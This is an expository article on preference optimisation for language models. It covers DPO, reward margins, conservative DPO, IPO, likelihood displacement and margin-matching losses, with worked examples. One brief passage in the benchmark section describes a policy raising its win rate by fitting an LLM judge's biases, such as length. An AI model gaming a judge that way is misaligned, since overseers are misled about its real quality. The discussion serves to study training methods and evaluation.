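# Iterated preference optimisation of language models using reward margins

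## Preference pairs, reward models and the implicit reward

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and trains the model to favour responses like the better ones. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses only which response in each pair was better. A later family of methods also uses how much better it was. These methods need a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score. The difference between the two scores in a pair is the reward margin. Developers often run this training for several rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced.

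Preference optimisation comes fairly late in a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a vast amount of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation starts from the fine-tuned model and largely adjusts style and preferences that are hard to quantify. As of 2026, it is one of several training stages, which also include reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

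### Policies, pairs and scores

Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that response. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product is tiny for a response of normal length, so in practice researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned starting model, and the training objective penalises the policy for drifting from it.

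A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). In the classic recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both responses and a person picks one. Language models now do much of the picking, in large part because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a comparison by a leading model costs under a cent. A reward model can also be used to choose the responses. For the experiments in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA used a model to generate several responses to each prompt and a reward model to score them all. The top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random response became the rejected one. Pairs built this way come with a score for each response, which a method that uses only the chosen and rejected labels discards.

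A reward model is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. Nobody can supply the right number for it to learn, because labellers give comparisons. The bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 which assumes that every item has a hidden strength. It sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

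$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, which is one half at zero and approaches 1 as the number grows. A developer trains the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

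This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so scores can't be compared across prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and also the same best policy under the usual training objective. The margin within a pair is therefore the natural quantity to work with.

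### Two pairs with the same label

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses 4.1 and 3.9 in one preference pair, and 4 and 1 in another. The margins are 0.2 and 3, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into win probabilities of $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$ and $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. About 55 of 100 labellers would therefore prefer the chosen response in the first pair, and about 95 in the second. A dataset of labels records both pairs as "chosen beats rejected", although a different labeller would have reversed the first label nearly half the time.

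In general the reward margin is

$$b = \eta\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big],$$

where $\eta$ rescales the reward model's scores. The example has $\eta = 1$. The factor is there because reward models come in different units. Scores that fit the Bradley–Terry formula are on a log-odds scale, and only on that scale can one read $\sigma(b)$ directly as a win probability.

Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce preference data to chosen and rejected responses, even when labellers gave graded ratings. Meta kept the grades when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, using a loss that encouraged a wider score gap when the labellers' ratings were further apart. The Llama 3 team removed this margin term after seeing its benefit shrink with scale. This evidence concerns reward models, not policies, but it is a reason not to assume that a finer signal will help in policy training.

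### From the objective to the implicit reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. Without a limit this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its own training data, and the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

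$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy to increase reward.

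Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classic form, climbs this objective by trial. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the policy towards what scored well. The objective also has an exact solution, however, and it takes only a few lines to find. Both terms average over responses from $\pi$, so for each prompt the objective is the expectation of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the expectation of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

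$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

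The policy $\pi^*$ reweights the reference policy by multiplying each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalising. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one rise by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ in the close pair and $e^{3} \approx 20$ in the lopsided pair. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises these factors to 7.4 and roughly ten trillion.

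As a recipe the formula is hopeless, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of just 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

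The log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, makes sense for any policy $\pi$, whether or not anyone trained it on a reward model. It is the policy's implicit reward: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward function under which that policy would already be optimal. The constant still contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. Subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and it cancels, leaving the implicit margin, here with each model's terms grouped together and the prompt $x$ left out for brevity:

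$$a = \beta\,\Big(\big[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This expression takes little compute because it needs only four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −40 and −38, while the policy gives −39 and −41. The chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's is −2 under the reference policy and 2 under the policy, a shift of 4, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit margin is 0.4. $a$ captures only this relative shift. Log-probabilities of −45 and −47 under the policy would also give 0.4, although the policy would then be less likely than the reference policy to generate either response.

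### The DPO loss

One substitution remains. Put the implicit margin in place of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy itself assigns a probability $\sigma(a)$ to the event that the chosen response wins. Fitting the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as for a reward model, gives the DPO loss for a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a).$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, sampling or reinforcement learning, because it reduces the task to a classification problem on a fixed dataset. The change of variables loses no generality, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO became popular because it is simple. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the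 models trained with DPO or a variant.

A training step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-a)$. The weight is large when the policy has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the implicit margin $a$ grows. At the start the policy is identical to the reference policy, so $a = 0$ and $\sigma(-a)$ is one half for every pair. The close pair and the lopsided pair therefore have equal weight in the first update, and no term in the loss distinguishes them later. With one label per pair, the loss also keeps falling as long as $a$ grows, which causes the overfitting that *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses.

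For comparison, the policy that solves the original objective for the rescaled reward $\eta r$ has, by the inverted formula, an implicit margin equal to the reward margin on every pair. So $a = b$, which is 0.2 for the close pair and 3 for the lopsided one. Methods that match margins train the policy towards those values directly.

### Offline, online and iterated training

Offline training uses responses that a model generated before training began. Online training samples new responses from the policy and scores them during training. Iterated training proceeds in rounds. After each full pass, the trained model becomes the starting point for the next round, and usually also the new reference policy and the source of that round's responses.

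DPO was originally an offline method, and its derivation applies best when the reference policy is the model that wrote the responses. The responses in public datasets often come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

### Win rates and their judges

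Most of the evidence on these methods consists of win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a fixed opponent's, so 50% means parity. Sun and colleagues report win rates against the fine-tuned model from which training started, so a high figure there is not comparable with one against a strong commercial model.

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The judge is also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, it gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate is easy to inflate. When GPT-4 Turbo was compared with its own ordinary responses, its win rate was 22.9% when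 told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction is only partial. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 still rose from 18.2% with the concise instruction to 30.3% with the detailed one, a gain of 12 points compared with 15 before the correction. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since a fuller answer can be a better one.

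Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places in the ranking after the correction. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses. Any raw win rate for a preference-trained model therefore deserves some suspicion.

Arena-Hard uses fewer and harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena, using a language model to rate them on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The judge, for instance GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution first and then rates the tested model's response against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the resulting 1,000 judgments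 into a score. In a test on 20 models, Arena-Hard produced non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older test. This helps when comparing successive rounds of the same model, where the differences may be small.

In both benchmarks the judge is itself a language model. Lambert cites findings that such judges are inconsistent, favour long responses and prefer responses like their own. Length control addresses only the bias towards length. If a reward model that supplies the training signal shares the judge's biases, a policy can raise its benchmark score by producing responses that fit them. Both benchmarks also belong to what Lambert calls the early chat phase of evaluation, before developers turned to harder tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. A higher win rate on them is evidence that a GPT-4-class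 judge prefers a model's answers, but only indirect evidence that the answers are more often right.

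## Training on binary labels, and the fixed targets of conservative DPO and IPO

For a pair with one label, the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(a)$ has no minimum at any finite implicit margin $a$. Its slope in $a$ is $-\sigma(-a)$, which is negative everywhere, so each training step on the pair widens the margin. The steps get smaller as the margin grows, since $\sigma(-a)$ falls from 0.5 at $a = 0$ to 0.047 at $a = 3$ and 0.000045 at $a = 10$.

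On the close pair from the running example, the weight $\sigma(-a)$ is still 0.45 when $a$ reaches the reward margin of 0.2, so training continues past the margin at nearly full strength. On the lopsided pair, the weight has fallen to 0.047 by the time $a$ reaches the reward margin of 3. DPO therefore overshoots soonest on the pair where labellers were almost evenly split.

The growth is slow. If training could adjust $a$ freely, at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-a)$, then $a + e^a$ would grow linearly with the number of steps, and $a$ would grow roughly logarithmically. Reaching $a = 10$ would take about 140 times as many steps as reaching $a = 5$. A short training run can therefore show no obvious problem even though the loss has no finite optimum.

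### What the optimum permits

Fisch and colleagues worked out what a policy at the optimum looks like. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response, so the pairs do not constrain one another. Their Proposition 1 states that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any $\beta > 0$, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}$$

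is infinite for every pair. Corollary 1 describes these minima exactly: a policy is optimal if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and more than zero to every chosen one. There is no further condition, so one in a billion is enough for a chosen response.

A case with three possible responses makes this concrete. Response A beat response B, and response C appears nowhere in the data. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Consider two policies:

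| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Implicit margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | $0.9 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| Policy 2 | 0.001 | $0.001 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.999 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

Under both policies, A is $10^{20}$ times as likely as B, and the loss depends only on this ratio. Yet policy 2 almost never generates the response that the labeller preferred. Whether training ends up near policy 1 or policy 2 depends on the network and the optimiser.

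A larger $\beta$ slows this down. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is already at 0.01 when A is 100 times as likely as B, so the push to raise the ratio fades much earlier. The ratio still goes to infinity eventually. As Fisch and colleagues put it, $\beta$ limits how fast the optimiser reaches the degenerate solution but cannot change that solution. In the original objective, $\beta$ determines where the optimal policy lies. It loses that role here because a label that always comes out the same way implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty.

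One parameter per response is unrealistic. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit each other's effect. Fisch and colleagues argue that the setting is closer to practice than it looks, because datasets usually have one or at most a few labels per pair, while policies have billions of parameters.

Fisch and colleagues also analyse a model that does share parameters, a bag-of-words policy, which scores a response only by which words it contains and how often. Suppose it starts with all words equally likely and trains on "the cat sat" as the chosen response and "the dog sat" as the rejected one. The words common to both cancel, so training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The implicit margin grows as intended, but the policy eventually puts nearly all its probability on "cat cat cat", and the probabilities of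 both "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" go to zero. They prove that this happens faster the more alike the two responses are.

### Likelihood displacement

Large models show a milder form of the same behaviour. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how, during DPO training of a 340-billion-parameter model, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell steadily as the gap between them widened, even where the chosen responses were good. With longer training, the policy tended to overfit, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, but DPO still widens the gap in those pairs, which the report calls "unlearning" high-quality responses. *C-3DPO* (2025) describes the same fall in both probabilities, sometimes to zero, in several DPO-style algorithms.

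In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

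To see where the probability goes, they used prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three small models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. In every run, the probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 at some point during training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

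This happens because a language model scores each token $t$ by taking the dot product of a vector $h$, computed from the text so far, and a stored vector $w_t$. The larger the product, the more probable the token. The log-probability of the chosen token minus that of the rejected one is $(w_+ - w_-)\cdot h$, so a training step on $h$ moves it in the direction $w_+ - w_-$. The score of any other token then changes in proportion to $w_t \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$.

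Suppose these vectors have one dimension, negation, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" gives a direction of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The scores change by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" also becomes more likely.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They sum the vectors $h$ along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained separately on five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each with a higher score than the last. Each step up in score made the change in the chosen responses' log-probability more negative, from a gain on the lowest-scoring pairs to a loss on the highest.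 A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not usefully predict these changes.

Their most worrying result is that DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often even when the training data favours refusals. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set. They marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO on this data, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The familiar trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drop, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

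Random tie-breaking gave similar results, so the labels on the pairs of refusals held almost no information, yet DPO still pushed the responses apart. A loss with a target margin near zero would have barely separated the responses in such pairs. This is a limited argument for using the reward margin, because similar responses do not always have similar scores. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can differ by a single digit that makes one of them wrong. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be benign in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

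### Adding a supervised loss

A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(a) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

The extra term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, weighted by $\lambda$. In the three-response case it is $0.1\lambda$ for policy 1 and $6.9\lambda$ for policy 2, so the total loss is now lower for the policy that writes A. But the implicit margin is still unbounded, because the best policy puts all its probability on A and none on B, whatever $\beta$ is.

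The supervised term also teaches the policy to imitate the chosen responses, so these must be good, not just better than the rejected ones. NVIDIA therefore used its reward model to pick pairs with high-quality chosen responses where no verifiable answer was available, which left 160,000 examples, and tried values of $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 0.001. After this DPO stage, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose only from 87.9% to 88.5%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.99 to 7.90. NVIDIA then trained the model further with a loss that matches reward margins.

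In the refusal experiment, the added loss prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

### One label per pair, or many

There is a good reply on DPO's behalf. Suppose many people label the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The average loss is then

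$$-p\,\log\sigma(a) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-a),$$

and its slope in $a$ is $-p\,\sigma(-a) + (1-p)\,\sigma(a) = \sigma(a) - p$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(a) = p$, that is, at

$$a = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This optimum is finite whenever the labellers disagree at all. If 55 of 100 labellers prefer the chosen response in the close pair, DPO's optimum is 0.2, and if 95 of 100 prefer it in the lopsided pair, the optimum is 2.9. These are the reward margins, up to rounding, and DPO would reach them without a reward model. The margin is unbounded because each pair has only one label, so the observed $p$ is always 1.

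A few extra labels do not solve the problem. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that a response which people prefer 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in a small sample. With three labellers, the chance is about 51%. For the lopsided pair, there is about a 60% chance that ten labellers would all agree, which would make the optimum infinite again. Few developers will pay for a hundred human comparisons per pair. For pairs on which nobody disagrees, such as a program that runs and one that crashes, the true $p$ may be 1, and then no amount of labelling makes the optimum finite.

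A reward model usually trains on the same single labels as DPO, with the same kind of loss, so its ideal scores would also be infinitely far apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice, because developers regularise them, and so their scores stay finite. Finite rewards keep the penalty for leaving the reference policy effective, and DPO loses this safeguard when it skips the reward model. The reward model's advantage therefore depends on how people train it and is not guaranteed by the Bradley–Terry loss.

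### Conservative DPO

If collecting many labels is too expensive, one can pretend to have them. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and averages the DPO loss over both possibilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(a) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-a).$$

This is the many-labeller loss with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the same derivation applies. The slope is $\sigma(a) - (1-\varepsilon)$, and the minimum is at

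$$a = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the target is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, and training treats every pair as if nine out of ten labellers had agreed. It widens margins below 2.2, slightly more gently than DPO does (at $a = 0$ the slope is −0.4 instead of −0.5), and narrows margins above 2.2. The narrowing is weak, because the slope never exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.1$ however far the margin overshoots, whereas it approaches −0.9 for a pair that the policy has badly in the wrong order.

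Conservative DPO limits the harm from a wrong label, but a mislabelled pair still trains the model towards a margin of 2.2 in the wrong direction. The larger problem is that a developer has to choose one error rate, $\varepsilon$, for the whole dataset. To match the chance that another labeller would disagree, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.45 for the close pair and 0.05 for the lopsided one, giving target margins of 0.2 and 2.9.

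### IPO and the Bradley–Terry assumption

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), instead trace the infinite margins to the Bradley–Terry assumption, which converts preference probabilities into rewards on a log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.2 to the reward difference, raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 adds almost 4, and certainty requires an infinite difference. The assumption also rules out cycles, so if people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

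Their general objective leaves the scale open. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ any function that does not decrease. Then, for each prompt, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective has the same solution as standard RLHF and DPO. IPO takes $\Psi(q) = q$, the identity function that gives the method its name. The quantity to maximise is then a win probability, which can't exceed 1.

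In effect, the reward of a response is now $p(y \succ \mu)$, its expected win rate against a random response from $\mu$. The closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective carries over, with this win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

The optimal implicit margin between two responses is therefore $p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)$, the difference between their expected win rates, which always lies between −1 and 1. This margin also makes sense when preferences form a cycle. If three equally common responses each beat the next in the cycle, each wins half the time against $\mu$, so all the margins are zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions.

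To turn this into a loss, write $\delta = a/\beta$ for the difference of log-ratios before the multiplication by $\beta$. The population objective, meaning the one for unlimited data, is a regression of $\delta$ on the scaled difference in win rates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \mu}\left[\Big(\delta(y,y') - \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

The win rates are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing their difference with a single label $I$, equal to 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, changes the expected loss only by a constant. This is surprising because the average of $I$ for a given pair is $p(y \succ y')$, not the difference in win rates. The replacement works because $\delta$ is a term for $y$ minus the same kind of term for $y'$, and both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$. Over many pairs, each response is compared with a representative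 sample of other responses, so its results average to its win rate.

Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. As $(y_w, y_l)$ it has $I = 1$, and as $(y_l, y_w)$ it has $I = 0$, with $\delta$ changing sign. The average of the two terms is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\delta - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + \delta^2\Big] = \Big(\delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

which gives the IPO loss as people use it:

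$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The minimum is at $\beta\delta = a = 1/2$, the midpoint between the values for a win (1) and a loss (0).

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues check this on a case with two responses, equally likely under both $\mu$ and the reference policy, where everyone prefers the first. When a response is compared with a random draw from $\mu$, the draw is the same response half the time, which counts as a tie. The first response therefore has a win rate of $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3/4$ and the second has one of $1/4$, a difference of 1/2. IPO's optimal policy writes the first response with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 for $\beta = 10$. DPO's optimal policy writes it with probability 1 in all three cases. So under IPO, $\beta$ controls the distance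 from the reference policy even when preferences are certain.

Numerical experiments with three responses showed the same contrast. When each of the three pairs had one label and all the labels fit a single ranking, DPO converged to always choosing the top response at every $\beta$ the authors tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. These were toy problems, and the authors left language models to future work.

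### What a finite target leaves open

Real datasets often break the conditions of the proof behind IPO. The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from the same policy, but in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, for example, the chosen response is the best of several and the rejected one is random, so the two are not compared against the same kinds of response. Incomplete comparisons also affect the margins. Fisch and colleagues consider three ranked responses. If the data contain only the comparisons between neighbours, IPO sets each of those margins to 1/2, which puts the best and worst responses 1 apart. If the data also include the label that the best beats the worst, the three targets conflict, because the margin between best and worst should be both 1/2 and the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise puts the best and worst only 2/3 apart.

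Fisch and colleagues count this against IPO, since extra evidence that the best response is better than the worst shrinks the margin between them. In IPO's defence, if the three responses are equally common, their expected win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so 2/3 is exactly the target margin under the population objective. The margin learned from incomplete data was the wrong one. But developers have incomplete data, so the criticism still holds in practice.

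A finite target for the margin stops one kind of overfitting, but a loss that depends only on the difference between two responses doesn't fix the probability of either one, or of responses outside the data. In the three-response case with A, B and C, and $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is zero whenever A is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as B. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.999 can meet this condition, and so can one that mostly writes A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note in an appendix that the optimum is unique only if the dataset's policy can produce every response that the trained policy can. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well, both in the one-token experiments and in the tests of their similarity score.

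### The same target for every pair

Neither conservative DPO nor IPO uses any information about how much better the chosen response was. For the two pairs in the running example, the targets for the implicit margin are:

| Method | Close pair ($b = 0.2$) | Lopsided pair ($b = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label | infinite | infinite |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| IPO, one label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
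| DPO, 100 labels | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Like DPO, IPO could distinguish the pairs if each had many labels. With only two possible responses, equally common in the data, its targets would be $p - 1/2$, or 0.05 and 0.45. With one label per pair, the targets are equal. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), a uniform target of 1/2 is too high for close pairs, where it amplifies the training signal, and too low for clear ones, where it dampens it. Changing $\varepsilon$ in conservative DPO moves both targets together, and changing $\beta$ in IPO scales the required shift in the policy's probabilities by the same factor for both pairs.

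Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, describe the missing information more broadly. A label that one response beat another doesn't show whether both are good, both are poor, or one is good and the other poor. Pushing the two apart makes sense only in the last case. If both are good, the policy should imitate both, and if both are poor, it should move away from both. The reward margin distinguishes a near tie from a clear win, which a binary label can't do, but it doesn't distinguish two good responses from two poor ones, because either pair can have a margin of 0.2.

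## Matching the reward model's margin

A reward model can give the close pair and the lopsided pair different targets. Margin matching trains the policy until its implicit margin $a$ on each pair equals the reward margin $b$, which is 0.2 for the close pair and 3 for the lopsided one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{D}\,[\,a \,\|\, b\,],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is a distance that is zero when $a = b$ and positive otherwise. Sun and colleagues work mainly with two distances. One is the squared distance, $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. The other is the Bernoulli KL divergence, which converts both margins into win probabilities and compares those:

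$$\mathrm{KL}[p_b\,\|\,p_a] = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

The two objectives have the same optimum if the policy can match every margin. They differ in how strongly they correct a given error, so they trade off errors across pairs differently when the policy can't match every margin.

### One training step

In the offline version, the developer scores all the responses once before training and stores the scores. The lopsided pair can serve as an example, with $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probabilities from the earlier example. The reference policy assigns −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one, while the policy being trained assigns −39 and −41.

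1. The stored scores are 4 and 1, so $b = 3$.
2. The four log-probabilities give $a = 0.4$, as before.
3. The squared loss is $\tfrac12(0.4 - 3)^2 = 3.38$, and its slope in $a$ is $a - b = -2.6$.
4. The gradient is $\beta(a-b) = -0.26$ with respect to the chosen response's log-probability and $+0.26$ with respect to the rejected one's. Gradient descent therefore pushes the first up and the second down.

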